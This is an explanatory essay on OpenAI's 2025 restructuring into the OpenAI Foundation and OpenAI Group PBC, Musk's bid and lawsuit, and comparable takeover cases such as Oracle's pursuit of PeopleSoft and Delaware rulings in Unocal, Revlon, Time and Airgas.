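Altman also described the new plan as a change of structure and "not a sale". OpenAI's lawyers relied on this distinction ten days later in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which answered the April petition. The petitioners had cited Musk's $97.4 billion bid when they asked Bonta to have the nonprofit's assets valued. The lawyers replied in a footnote that the bid would have been irrelevant even if it had been genuine, because control of OpenAI was not changing hands.

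The lawyers also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them conventional shares. They were arguing for their client, but SoftBank's terms support this claim.

### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalisation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

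At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It will get those shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the higher the price is then. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion.

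In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim on all profits above the investors' caps. It is hard to tell whether this was fair. Not For Private Gain noted in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI had not fully disclosed the terms of the warrant or the details of the caps. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) promised that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but he gave no timetable.

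Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, the Foundation's Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, and other shareholders have a limited power to do so. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour for it to pass. The Foundation would then appoint the replacement.

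These rules also protect OpenAI against a takeover. Someone who bought most of the ordinary shares still could not appoint any directors. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to sell the company, to change its mission or to let any new class of shares vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, but it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. The memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change.

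On most questions, the PBC's directors have the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. For example, if testers found that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, the directors could not consider lost revenue when deciding whether to delay it. They may still consider shareholders' interests when deciding how much to spend on lobbying, which Not For Private Gain criticized.

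The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He is not allowed to be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

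The committee already had much of this authority. The memorandum refers to powers that the nonprofit's board granted the committee on 15 September 2024, before Jennings opened her review, so the officials mainly stopped OpenAI from removing an existing safeguard. They were less strict about overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and the officials required only one of them to leave it within a year.

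The following comparison draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balance mission and returns | Mission alone on safety, a balance elsewhere |
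| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% (reported) and all profits above the caps | Shares worth about $30 billion (reported) | 26% of shares and a warrant |
| Governing artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other critics thought the agreement was full of holes. OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties.

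### How new investment affects the stakes

The stakes were 26%, 27% and 47% on the day the deal closed. When a company sells new shares, the percentage held by anyone who does not buy more shrinks. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged total and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4%. The California memorandum does not guarantee the Foundation a minimum stake.

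SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 26 December 2025, which brought its stake to about 11%. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the round's total from all investors at $41 billion, slightly more than planned. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives the same combined total.

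The Foundation's percentage stake after the 2026 funding rounds is uncertain. At the May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion. Brockman said at the trial that the stake was worth at least $150 billion, which would be about 18%. He may have been rounding down or using an older valuation, so the true percentage was probably between the two.

The Foundation's right to appoint directors comes from its Class N shares, so dilution does not affect it. But dilution makes it easier for other shareholders to remove those directors. If the Foundation held 18%, other shareholders could remove them with about 81% of the remaining shares, compared with 90% in October 2025.

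### Whether Musk changed the terms

The record suggests that the attorneys general did more than Musk to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, four months before his bid, and that date is harder to dispute than the later accounts from her department and OpenAI. Her department said she had focused from the start of the review on the priority of the mission and on the nonprofit's control and fair treatment, but it published this after she had won most of what she wanted. OpenAI also credited the two officials, but by then it was suing Musk over the bid and had reason not to credit him.

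Four days after OpenAI's board rejected the bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board. This report, from 18 February 2025, is the best evidence that the bid affected control. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, explained that these rights could help the board fend off hostile bids and overrule other investors. The Class N shares that OpenAI created eight months later do much the same thing.

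So the bid may well have prompted the idea, or at least made it more attractive. But the nonprofit's directors did not need special voting rights to stop Musk's offer, since they could refuse to sell, and did. The rights would have been useful against a future buyer of the new company's shares. Nolan noted that they would also answer the criticism that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. According to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025), OpenAI had made no firm decision at that point. It was still talking to the officials when it announced the reversal in May.

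The bid may also have made it more expensive for OpenAI to take control from the nonprofit, and so more attractive to leave control there. The footnote in the lawyers' letter to Bonta shows that the lawyers had seen this advantage by May, but not that the board changed its plan to gain it.

The effect on price is harder to isolate because OpenAI's value was rising fast. Not For Private Gain calculated that the $30 billion reported in January 2025 was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. If the nonprofit had kept the same percentage, growth to a $500 billion valuation alone would have raised its stake to between $44 billion and $96 billion. The remaining $34 billion to $86 billion came from giving the nonprofit a larger share.

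Musk could have helped bring about that larger share. The April petitioners used his figure, so it certainly reached Bonta. At one stage OpenAI proposed a stake of $100 billion, which Public Citizen urged both officials to reject in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. That is just above Musk's offer, and OpenAI may have wanted to be able to say that it had beaten him, or it may simply have chosen a round number.

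However, the nonprofit's reported stake was already at least 25% in October 2024, well before the bid, and it ended up with 26%. If that report is the starting point, the higher price came almost entirely from OpenAI's growth. The nonprofit still got a better deal than the one reported in 2024, because it received the warrant and kept control. The starting point is uncertain, though, because Nolan cited a report that Altman had suggested paying about half of Musk's offer, or nearly $49 billion.

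Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the transaction, so she did not have to rely on Musk's figure or OpenAI's. Moelis may have considered Musk's bid, but the bid does not appear in her department's announcement or in the California memorandum, which also contains no price. Bonta's office relied on information from OpenAI that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit.

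There is less evidence that the lawsuit changed the terms. OpenAI announced its reversal four days after the judge let Musk's charitable trust claim proceed, but the talks were probably well advanced by then, because four days is very little time to redesign a company and clear the new plan with two states. The lawsuit may have helped indirectly by giving other critics a place to make their case. A group of former employees filed a proposed brief supporting Musk that called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard", and OpenAI's lawyers quoted that phrase to Bonta in defence of the 2019 structure. But former employees also wrote to the officials directly, and did not need Musk's lawsuit to do so.

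Nor did the bid or the lawsuit make OpenAI miss SoftBank's deadline. OpenAI finished with two months to spare, and SoftBank paid in full.

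## Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, 2003 to 2005

Musk's bid for OpenAI's nonprofit was over in four days and did little visible damage. A bid for an ordinary company can last much longer, because the bidder can keep appealing to the shareholders after the directors refuse. In June 2003 the software company Oracle made an unsolicited bid for a competitor, PeopleSoft, and kept it open for eighteen months. Some of PeopleSoft's customers put off purchases while they waited for the outcome. PeopleSoft accused Oracle of bidding only to hurt it, much as OpenAI later accused Musk, but Oracle went on to buy the company.

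### From $16 to $26.50

Oracle and PeopleSoft both sold the large programs that organisations use to run payrolls, accounts and personnel records. On 2 June 2003 PeopleSoft announced a merger with a smaller competitor, J.D. Edwards, which would move it past Oracle into second place in this market, behind the German company SAP. Four days later Oracle said it would offer PeopleSoft's shareholders $16 a share in cash.

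The offer depended on antitrust clearance, on a majority of shareholders accepting, and on PeopleSoft's board removing its poison pill, a defence that dilutes the stake of any buyer who passes a set share of the stock without the board's consent. Oracle (2003) told analysts that morning that the offer did not depend on raising money or on inspecting PeopleSoft's books. The price was only about 6% above the previous day's close. PeopleSoft's shares ended the day at $17.82, so a shareholder who wanted to sell could get more on the open market.

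*Oracle v. PeopleSoft* (Millstone and Subramanian, 2007) describes PeopleSoft's defense as an unusually long use of a poison pill against an all-cash, fully financed offer.

| When | Price per share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | $16 | PeopleSoft's board refused |
| June 2003 | $19.50 | The board refused |
| February 2004 | $26 | The board refused, and the US government sued to block the purchase |
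| May 2004 | $21 | Oracle lowered its offer, and the board refused |
| November 2004 | $24 | Oracle called this its "best and final" offer, and the board refused |
| December 2004 | $26.50 | The board agreed |

The final price was 66% above Oracle's first offer. Internet News' *PeopleSoft 'Poison Pill' Hearing on Ice* valued the $24 offer at $9.2 billion, which would put the final price at a little over $10 billion in total.

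According to The Register (2004), PeopleSoft's board did not ask its advisers to consider Oracle's first two offers. It examined the $26 offer but decided that this also undervalued the company. When Oracle resumed its pursuit at a lower price, the directors already knew it had once been willing to pay $26. Subramanian (2007), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of PeopleSoft’s (Defective) Poison Pill*, argued that Oracle had made a negotiated purchase extremely expensive for itself by revealing this. A bid can therefore set a price that the seller later expects from the bidder as well as from other buyers.

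### Why customers stopped buying

PeopleSoft's customers had much more at stake than the price of a licence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order Thereon* (2004) that licence and maintenance fees made up only 10% to 15% of what a system like PeopleSoft's cost a customer. The rest went on training, consultants and connecting the new software to the old. A customer who paid $1 million in fees might therefore spend $7 million to $10 million altogether, and could lose most of it if the product were discontinued.

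On the day it announced the bid, Oracle said it would not actively sell PeopleSoft's products to new customers. It promised to support existing customers and to let them move to the equivalent Oracle product without paying another licence fee. But the licence fee would have been only a small part of the cost of moving. PeopleSoft's *First Amended Complaint* (2003) cited an estimate by the research firm Meta Group that switching would take about 80% of the work of a new installation.

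Even a modest chance that Oracle's bid would succeed and cost them several million dollars gave customers good reason to postpone a purchase for a few months. Los Angeles County suspended talks with PeopleSoft over a $100 million project to manage its finances, saying it saw no point in paying to negotiate while the outcome was unknown. PeopleSoft alleged that two public bodies had delayed or cancelled contracts worth more than $170 million. It did not separate the delays from the cancellations, although a late sale costs a company much less than a lost one.

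PeopleSoft also accused Oracle of encouraging customers to wait. On the day of the announcement, an Oracle representative allegedly told a customer that buying a PeopleSoft product would be "dangerous". Another research firm, Gartner, advised its clients not to sign with PeopleSoft until they knew whether Oracle was serious, and Oracle allegedly sent Gartner's report to PeopleSoft's customers. The complaint quotes an Oracle executive who asked an analyst to highlight the advice to "wait on purchases until this is over".

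Another competitor, SAP, also benefited. By 10 June its salespeople were contacting PeopleSoft's customers and offering them financial incentives to switch. Oracle would not gain those who switched to SAP even if it bought PeopleSoft, so a bidder who really wanted the company had some reason to limit the damage.

The effects could outlast the bid. PeopleSoft's damages expert, Professor Hall, used Gibrat's law, a rule of thumb that a company's expected growth in dollars is proportional to its size. A company that lost a tenth of its business would then grow at the usual percentage rate and remain a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. Analysis Group's *PeopleSoft v. Oracle* reports that Oracle tried and failed to have his testimony excluded. However, the law describes an average tendency among companies, and some customers who had only delayed buying would presumably have come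 back.

Arlen (2006), in *Regulating Post-Bid Embedded Defenses*, explained why PeopleSoft was especially vulnerable. Its customers depended on long-term support that no contract could fully guarantee, and a pending bid made PeopleSoft's assurances less believable. She concluded that directors need to be able to respond quickly to such a bid, without first asking shareholders.

### The refund promise

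PeopleSoft responded in June 2003 with its Customer Assurance Program, which promised customers two to five times their licence fees if someone bought the company and then reduced support for its products. PeopleSoft would owe the money, so the cost would fall on its new owner.

This gave customers a reason to buy without waiting for the bid to end. The refunds were large relative to the licence fees but may not have covered the full cost of an installation. If the fees were at most 15% of that cost, a fivefold refund would have covered no more than 75% of it.

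The promise also made PeopleSoft more expensive to acquire, because each new contract that included it added to what a buyer might owe. In October 2003 PeopleSoft broadened the terms. Out-Law reported that the promise would now apply if someone bought the company within two years, instead of one, and stopped selling its products within four. By then the refunds could cost a buyer more than $800 million, according to Internet News' *PeopleSoft Extends Customer Refund Program*. That was over a tenth of Oracle's offer at the time, and equal to about $2 a share that Oracle might otherwise have paid PeopleSoft's shareholders.

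A group of those shareholders asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how directors run Delaware companies, to stop the expansion. Oracle had already filed a lawsuit there against the poison pill, and it now added similar objections. Its spokesman called the refund promise "management entrenchment at its worst". PeopleSoft answered that Oracle would owe nothing if it supported the products as it said it would.

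PeopleSoft's argument had merit, but the refund promise was harder to undo than an ordinary poison pill. Directors who decide to accept an offer can usually withdraw a pill, and a court can order them to do so, but they cannot simply cancel a right that customers hold under signed contracts. Even if PeopleSoft's directors had later wanted to sell to Oracle, or shareholders had replaced them with directors who did, the refunds would have reduced what Oracle could pay.

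In May 2004 PeopleSoft settled with the shareholders, agreeing to change parts of the programme and to leave decisions about Oracle's bid to its independent directors. PeopleSoft said the plaintiffs now believed the refund promise served "a legitimate purpose" (quoted in Enterprise Apps Today's *PeopleSoft*). The judge, Leo Strine, rejected the settlement that November, after Oracle's $24 offer prompted another shareholder lawsuit (Computerworld New Zealand's *Judge rejects PeopleSoft class action settlement*).

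PeopleSoft said the programme had calmed its customers and helped it to a successful third quarter, according to PLANSPONSOR. It had an obvious interest in saying so while a court was considering the programme. But if the claim is right, a target can repair some of the harm from a pending bid, though its own shareholders bear part of the cost.

### Lawsuits in three courts

PeopleSoft sued Oracle in a California state court on 13 June 2003, a week after Oracle announced its bid. CNN/Money's *PeopleSoft sues Oracle* (2003) quotes PeopleSoft calling the bid "a sham tender offer aimed at destroying PeopleSoft's business". PeopleSoft alleged unfair business practices, interference with its customers and trade libel, which means damaging a business with false statements about its products. The lawsuit ended without a verdict after Oracle bought PeopleSoft. It shows how a takeover target can plead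 these claims, but gives OpenAI no ruling to rely on.

The US Department of Justice and ten states sued on 26 February 2004 to stop the purchase on antitrust grounds. They argued that only Oracle, PeopleSoft and SAP could supply "high function" personnel and financial software to the largest organisations. Oracle had faced PeopleSoft in 46% of its deals worth more than $500,000. Preston McAfee, an economist hired by the department, estimated that prices in this market would rise by 5% to 30% after a merger (CRN's *Takeover-Hungry Oracle Weighed Bids For Eight Other Companies Besides PeopleSoft*).

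Judge Vaughn Walker ruled for Oracle on 9 September 2004 because the government had not proved that this separate market existed. He found that "high function" software had no recognised meaning in the industry, and that suppliers sold the same code to large and medium-sized customers. The Department of Justice had bought financial software from a fourth company, AMS, shortly after suing. In *Lessons Learned from United States v. Oracle Corp*, Rosch (2012) added that the government's customer witnesses had explained which products they preferred, but not what they would do if Oracle raised its prices. Rosch was one of Oracle's lead trial lawyers, but the judge's opinion supports him on this point.

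The case prolonged the uncertainty but did not test whether Oracle had bid in good faith. The ruling came fifteen months after the announcement, and European regulators took until late October to approve the purchase. PeopleSoft's chief executive, Craig Conway, had argued from the start that the bid would fail an antitrust review. Rosch recalled that Oracle suspected Conway of lobbying the department to sue, which Conway denied. A long review helped PeopleSoft stay independent, but it also gave customers more time to worry.

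In October 2004 Strine held a two-week trial in Delaware on the poison pill and the refund promise. Computerworld New Zealand's *PeopleSoft, Oracle await Delaware court ruling* described the trial's second week as an extended negotiation. Oracle's executives criticised PeopleSoft's business, apparently to bring down the price, while PeopleSoft rewrote the refund promise for the sixth time. Dave Duffield, who had just replaced Conway as chief executive, testified that PeopleSoft might have accepted an offer if Oracle had dropped some of its terms and been serious about selling and supporting PeopleSoft's products.

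After the board rejected $24 a share in November, Strine asked for its reasons and set aside 13 and 14 December for a possible hearing. On 13 December the companies announced their agreement at $26.50. By 7 January 2005 Oracle had received more than 97% of PeopleSoft's shares, compared with about 10% in August 2003, when it was offering $19.50. The companies settled before Strine ruled on either defence, so the legality of the refund promise remained undecided.

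### What Oracle wanted

Oracle's internal emails contain some of the strongest evidence for PeopleSoft's view of the bid. On 2 June 2003, the day PeopleSoft announced its merger with J.D. Edwards, the Oracle executive Safra Catz wrote to the chief executive, Larry Ellison, that "now would be the time to launch". He replied, "Just what I was thinking." Ellison later called the plan a "war game in a box", prepared in case PeopleSoft agreed to buy J.D. Edwards. If he hoped to stop the merger, he failed, because it closed in July.

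The most quoted email came from Peggy O'Neill, who handled Oracle's relations with industry analysts. "We've certainly wounded PSFT," she wrote the day after the announcement, using PeopleSoft's stock symbol. She added that PeopleSoft would need time to recover even if Oracle never completed the purchase. PeopleSoft quoted both remarks in its complaint but left out the sentence between them. The full text, in O'Neill's *Heads Up* (2003), shows that she had been reading press coverage and thought the bid had drawn attention to PeopleSoft's weakness. She was pleased about the harm the bid had done, but she did not say that Oracle had made the bid to cause it.

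In another email, O'Neill quoted her colleague Chuck Phillips as saying that "the more something hurts PSFT", the more likely its share price was to fall and make $16 look attractive. This email makes Oracle look worse, but it is also evidence that the bid was sincere, because Phillips wanted Oracle to buy PeopleSoft as well as damage it. eWeek's *Oracle e-Mails Raise Questions About Motive* reports that Oracle accused PeopleSoft of using Oracle's emails out of context.

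Oracle could also have really wanted to buy PeopleSoft even though it planned to stop selling the company's products. A buyer might pay well for a competitor it means to close, though Conway compared the bid to asking for someone's dog in order to shoot it. On Oracle's call with analysts, Rick Sherlund of Goldman Sachs suggested that Oracle could collect perhaps $800 million a year from PeopleSoft's existing customers while removing a competitor.

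Oracle had considered buying PeopleSoft before the merger gave it a reason to interfere. In April 2003 its board discussed nine possible acquisitions, including PeopleSoft and J.D. Edwards, according to eWeek's *Oracle Eyed Other Deals*. Oracle then arranged the money, raised its price and fought the US government's antitrust suit at trial. If Ellison had wanted only to disrupt PeopleSoft, the suit would have given him a respectable excuse to withdraw. He had said in 2003 that a government refusal would end the matter (eWeek's *Oracle Plots Acquisition Course*).

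The purchase does not prove what Ellison intended in June 2003. He may have started with a low offer that would be useful whether or not it succeeded, and become committed later. The terms allowed for this. According to PeopleSoft, Oracle could withdraw if the shares became materially less valuable to Oracle, even if Oracle's own bid had caused the decline. Jim Shepherd, an analyst at AMR Research, said Oracle "wins either way", because it would either get PeopleSoft or disrupt PeopleSoft's merger.

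Customers will hesitate whether or not a bidder is sincere, so their hesitation is weak evidence of its intent. The bidder's spending and the risks it takes are better evidence. By that standard Musk's offer looks weaker than Oracle's, because his group enclosed no proof of funds and did not raise its price. But Oracle had not done much to prove it was serious in its first four days either. On 9 June 2003, three days after Oracle's announcement, Barron's reported that analysts and investment bankers seemed to agree that Ellison was "not terribly serious about buying PeopleSoft".

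## When directors may refuse a bid: Revlon, Time and Airgas

Oracle and PeopleSoft reached their agreement before a Delaware judge ruled on PeopleSoft's poison pill, but Delaware's courts have answered similar questions in other cases. Most large American companies incorporate there, so those rulings largely determine how much pressure an unsolicited bid puts on a for-profit target. Broadly, directors who have not decided to sell can refuse a very good price, but once they decide to sell control, they must seek the best price. A competitor's bid is therefore most powerful when the target is already up for sale.

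### Unocal and the poison pill

In April 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to pay the remaining shareholders in risky bonds that were supposedly also worth $54. Even a shareholder who thought $54 was too low had a reason to sell, because anyone who held out might end up with the bonds.

Unocal's bankers told its directors that the company was worth more than $60 a share. The directors offered to buy back shares from everyone except Mesa for debt with a face value of $72 a share. In *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the offer, including Mesa's exclusion.

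Judges normally defer to directors on business decisions, but directors who fight off a buyer may be protecting their own jobs. Since Unocal, directors who resist a bid have had to show that they had reasonable grounds to see it as a threat to the company, and that their defence was a reasonable response to that threat. A defence fails the test if it forces the board's own alternative on shareholders, or if it leaves a bidder no realistic chance of winning control through a shareholder vote.

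The best-known defence is the poison pill. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each and a pill that takes effect when a bidder acquires 15% of them. A bidder buys 15 million shares for $150 million. The pill then lets every other shareholder buy one new share for $5 for each share they already own. If they all do, the company has 185 million shares and an extra $425 million in cash, which makes each share worth about $7.70. The bidder's stake falls from 15% to 8%, and the bidder loses about $34 million to the other shareholders.

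Bidders almost never let this happen. They ask the directors to cancel the pill, or try to get shareholders to elect directors who will. The Delaware Supreme Court approved the pill's use in 1985, according to The Lipton Archive (2011), which publishes the memos of the law firm that invented the pill. Judges have struck down relatively few since, as *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022) notes. In 2021, Delaware's courts blocked a pill at the pipeline company Williams that took effect at only 5% ownership, after finding it more extreme than any they had reviewed before.

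### Revlon and the duty to get the best price

Also in 1985, the supermarket company Pantry Pride bid for Revlon, the cosmetics maker. Revlon's directors adopted a pill and rejected the early offers as far too low. When Pantry Pride raised its bid to $50 a share and then $53, the directors let Revlon's managers negotiate a sale to someone else.

Revlon's directors chose the investment firm Forstmann Little, which offered $57.25 against Pantry Pride's $56.25. They also gave Forstmann an option to buy valuable parts of the company cheaply if another bidder gained control, which discouraged higher bids. In return, Forstmann agreed to support the price of some Revlon notes whose holders were threatening to sue the directors.

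The Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order against the deal in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). The judges held that once Revlon's break-up was inevitable, its directors changed from "defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers". They then had to get shareholders the best price, and could not end the auction early to help the noteholders or protect themselves from a lawsuit.

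The judges did not object to the pill, which they said had helped push Pantry Pride's bids from a low of $42 to $58. A board can therefore use a defence to bargain for a higher price as well as to stay independent.

Terrell (2016), in *Revlon in Review*, lists three situations in which directors have a duty to get the best price: the company is up for sale, its break-up is inevitable, or a transaction will change who controls it. It is often unclear whether a particular deal fits any of them. Bainbridge, in *The Geography of Revlon-Land*, complained that the court's colourful talk of auctioneers obscured serious problems in the doctrine. These problems matter to competitors because a board planning a merger may not think it is selling the company.

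### Time and the right to keep to a plan

In 1989 Time Inc., the magazine publisher, planned to merge with the entertainment company Warner by exchanging shares. Paramount, which competed with Warner in film, offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash. The bid arrived barely two weeks before the shareholders were due to vote on the merger, according to Fortune (2012).

Time's directors refused and changed the deal so that it no longer needed a vote. Time would buy Warner, paying $70 a share in cash for 51% of the stock and cash and securities for the rest. Paramount raised its bid to $200 a share, and the directors refused again because they thought Warner offered better long-term value, according to Quimbee's *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Incorporated*.

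Paramount complained that Time Inc. had denied its shareholders a choice. Time Inc.'s own magazine, Time, reported that the Delaware judge William Allen nevertheless affirmed the directors' right to set strategy. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court agreed on 24 July 1989 in a statement that lasted less than a minute.

In their written opinion the following year, the judges explained that Time had not put itself up for sale by agreeing to merge with Warner, so its directors had no duty to seek the highest price. The directors did not have to give up a long-term plan for a quick profit unless there was "clearly no basis to sustain the corporate strategy". The judges also accepted that shareholders might sell their shares to Paramount because they did not understand what the Warner deal was worth.

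Paramount failed to buy Time, but the bid changed its competitor's finances. Time's original merger with Warner would have required little borrowing, whereas buying Warner left the combined company, Time Warner, with more than $10 billion of debt. A bid can therefore do a competitor lasting harm even if the competitor's directors are free to refuse it, although in this case Time's directors chose to take on the debt.

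### Airgas and the limits of a fully financed bid

In October 2009 Air Products, an industrial gas company, privately offered $60 a share in its own stock for Airgas, which sold gas in cylinders. After Airgas refused this and a $62 offer of cash and stock, Air Products made a $60 cash offer directly to Airgas's shareholders in February 2010. It raised the cash offer to $63.50 in July, $65.50 in September and finally $70 in December.

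The Airgas directors refused every time. They maintained that Airgas would sell for at least $78 a share. They thought the shares would trade at about $60 without the bid, and they added a 30% takeover premium to reach $78.

Airgas had a poison pill that took effect at 15%, and its shareholders elected only a third of the directors each year. In September 2010, shareholders gave Air Products' candidates all three available seats. Air Products had promised these candidates would be independent, and they were. After a third investment bank advised that $70 was too low, they joined the other directors in refusing the bid, and one of the three told the board, "We have to protect the pill."

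Judge William Chandler ruled for Airgas in February 2011, with evident reluctance. He wrote in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* that the offer put no improper pressure on shareholders, since it promised them all the same cash price and was already financed. Shareholders had also had over a year to hear the board's objections, and he thought the pill had served its purpose.

But earlier rulings, including the one on Time, required the judge to treat a low price as a threat. Almost half the shares belonged to short-term traders who would probably take $70 whatever Airgas might be worth later. He also held that the pill delayed Air Products without making victory impossible, because the bidder could try to win more board seats at the next annual meeting, about seven months away.

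Chandler insisted that directors cannot "just say no". They must investigate the offer in good faith, take outside advice and convince a judge that the bid is a real threat. But a careful and independent board can evidently refuse for a long time. Morgan Lewis' *The End of Shotgun Weddings in Delaware* (2011) also highlights the ruling's point that a bidder cannot trigger the Revlon duty simply by offering more than the market price.

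Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) suggested that Air Products might have succeeded if its candidates had promised to remove the pill. That is possible, but three of ten directors could not have removed it alone, and the promise would have made them look less independent to the shareholders whose votes they needed.

Air Products withdrew after the ruling. In November 2015 Air Liquide (2015), a French competitor, agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, slightly more than twice the price Airgas's directors had refused.

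This supports the directors' view that $70 was too low, but less strongly than it first appears. Someone who had taken $70 in February 2011 and put it in an S&P 500 index fund would have had roughly $120 by then, counting dividends. Fox Business' *Air Liquide To Buy Airgas In Deal Valued At $13.4 Billion* reports that Airgas's last price before the announcement was $106.18. So before the Air Liquide deal, shareholders would probably have done at least as well by selling in 2011 and buying the index.

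Most of the benefit of holding out therefore came from a second buyer, Air Liquide, which may have paid too much. Smith (2015) reported that Air Liquide's shares fell by more than 6%, which suggested that investors thought the price was too generous. Other refusals have turned out badly. Yahoo's directors refused $31 a share from Microsoft in February 2008, and by November Yahoo's shares had dropped below $10, partly because of the financial crisis.

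### How Comcast raised the price of Fox

In December 2017 Disney agreed to buy most of 21st Century Fox, Rupert Murdoch's film and television group. Comcast, the cable company that owns NBCUniversal, had also wanted it and made a higher offer six months later.

| When | Bidder | Price per Fox share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Disney | $28 in shares | $52.4 billion |
| 13 June 2018 | Comcast | $35 in cash | $65 billion |
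| 20 June 2018 | Disney | $38 in cash and shares | $71.3 billion |

Disney raised its price by $18.9 billion, or 36%, a week after Comcast's bid. Comcast gave up in July, and Disney completed the purchase the following March.

Fox's shareholders gained $10 a share. The Murdoch family owned about 17% of the company, so it gained roughly $3.2 billion. Disney's shareholders bore the cost. Disney had planned to pay entirely in shares but now needed about $36 billion in cash, which meant borrowing heavily. Comcast paid only its own lawyers, advisers and lenders.

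Comcast's bid may not have caused the whole increase. A large cut in US corporate tax became law about a week after the first agreement, making Fox's future profits more valuable. But Disney would have had little reason to pay another $18.9 billion if nobody else had been bidding.

Comcast's bid worked because Fox was already selling and its shareholders still had to approve the deal. Few of them would have voted for $28 from Disney when they could get $35 from Comcast. Musk's group had no such shareholders to appeal to when it bid for OpenAI's nonprofit.

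A price-setting bid is also risky for the bidder. If Disney had walked away, Comcast might have had to spend $65 billion on Fox. That did not worry Comcast, which wanted Fox, but it would deter a bidder that was only pretending to want its target.

The target or another bidder can use the same tactic in return. Comcast and Fox competed to buy the British broadcaster Sky, of which Fox owned 39%. Comcast won in September 2018 at £17.28 a share, 61% more than Fox's original offer of £10.75. Fox then sold its stake to Comcast at the price it had helped push up.

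### Why Revlon does not fit a charity

Allen, the judge in the Time case, explained the Revlon duty in another 1989 decision. When a company is for sale, he wrote, "for the present shareholders, there is no long run." They will have no stake in the company after the sale, so price is nearly all that matters to them.

A charity's beneficiaries still depend on it after it sells an asset, but applying Revlon would have required the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit to consider only the price, not whether the charity could still stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

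Treating the nonprofit like an ordinary owner would not have helped Musk much either. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and Delaware law does not normally require a controlling shareholder to sell, even at a very good price.

Part of Revlon's reasoning does apply to nonprofits. The court objected to directors who favoured one buyer partly to protect themselves, and a charity regulator would have similar concerns about a cheap sale to insiders. Price still matters, because a nonprofit that sells its assets must get fair market value, as Business Law Today's *Current Month (February 2025)* notes.

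Legal scholars disagreed about how far ordinary takeover law applied to OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui of UCLA took the position closest to Revlon. She told Fortune that once a company has said it is considering a sale, it must at least consider unsolicited bids from outsiders. By contrast, David Yosifon, who teaches corporate governance at Santa Clara University, said that corporate law gives existing boards tremendous authority to resist such bids, according to Kowatek's *How Musk's $97.4B bid could gum up OpenAI's for-profit conversion*. Robert Bartlett's view, that the board could refuse Musk but not ignore his price, falls between the two.

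The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Chan Loui was describing a duty to consider a bid, which is much weaker than a duty to accept the highest one. In a statement to The New York Times, quoted in *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid for Control of the Company* (2025), Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, also spoke of a duty to "carefully consider the bid in good faith". The remaining dispute is whether OpenAI's original plan was a sale at all. Chan Loui had good reason to treat it as one, because the nonprofit was going to exchange control for shares. Yosifon's point fits better if the board was only reorganising a company it meant to keep independent.

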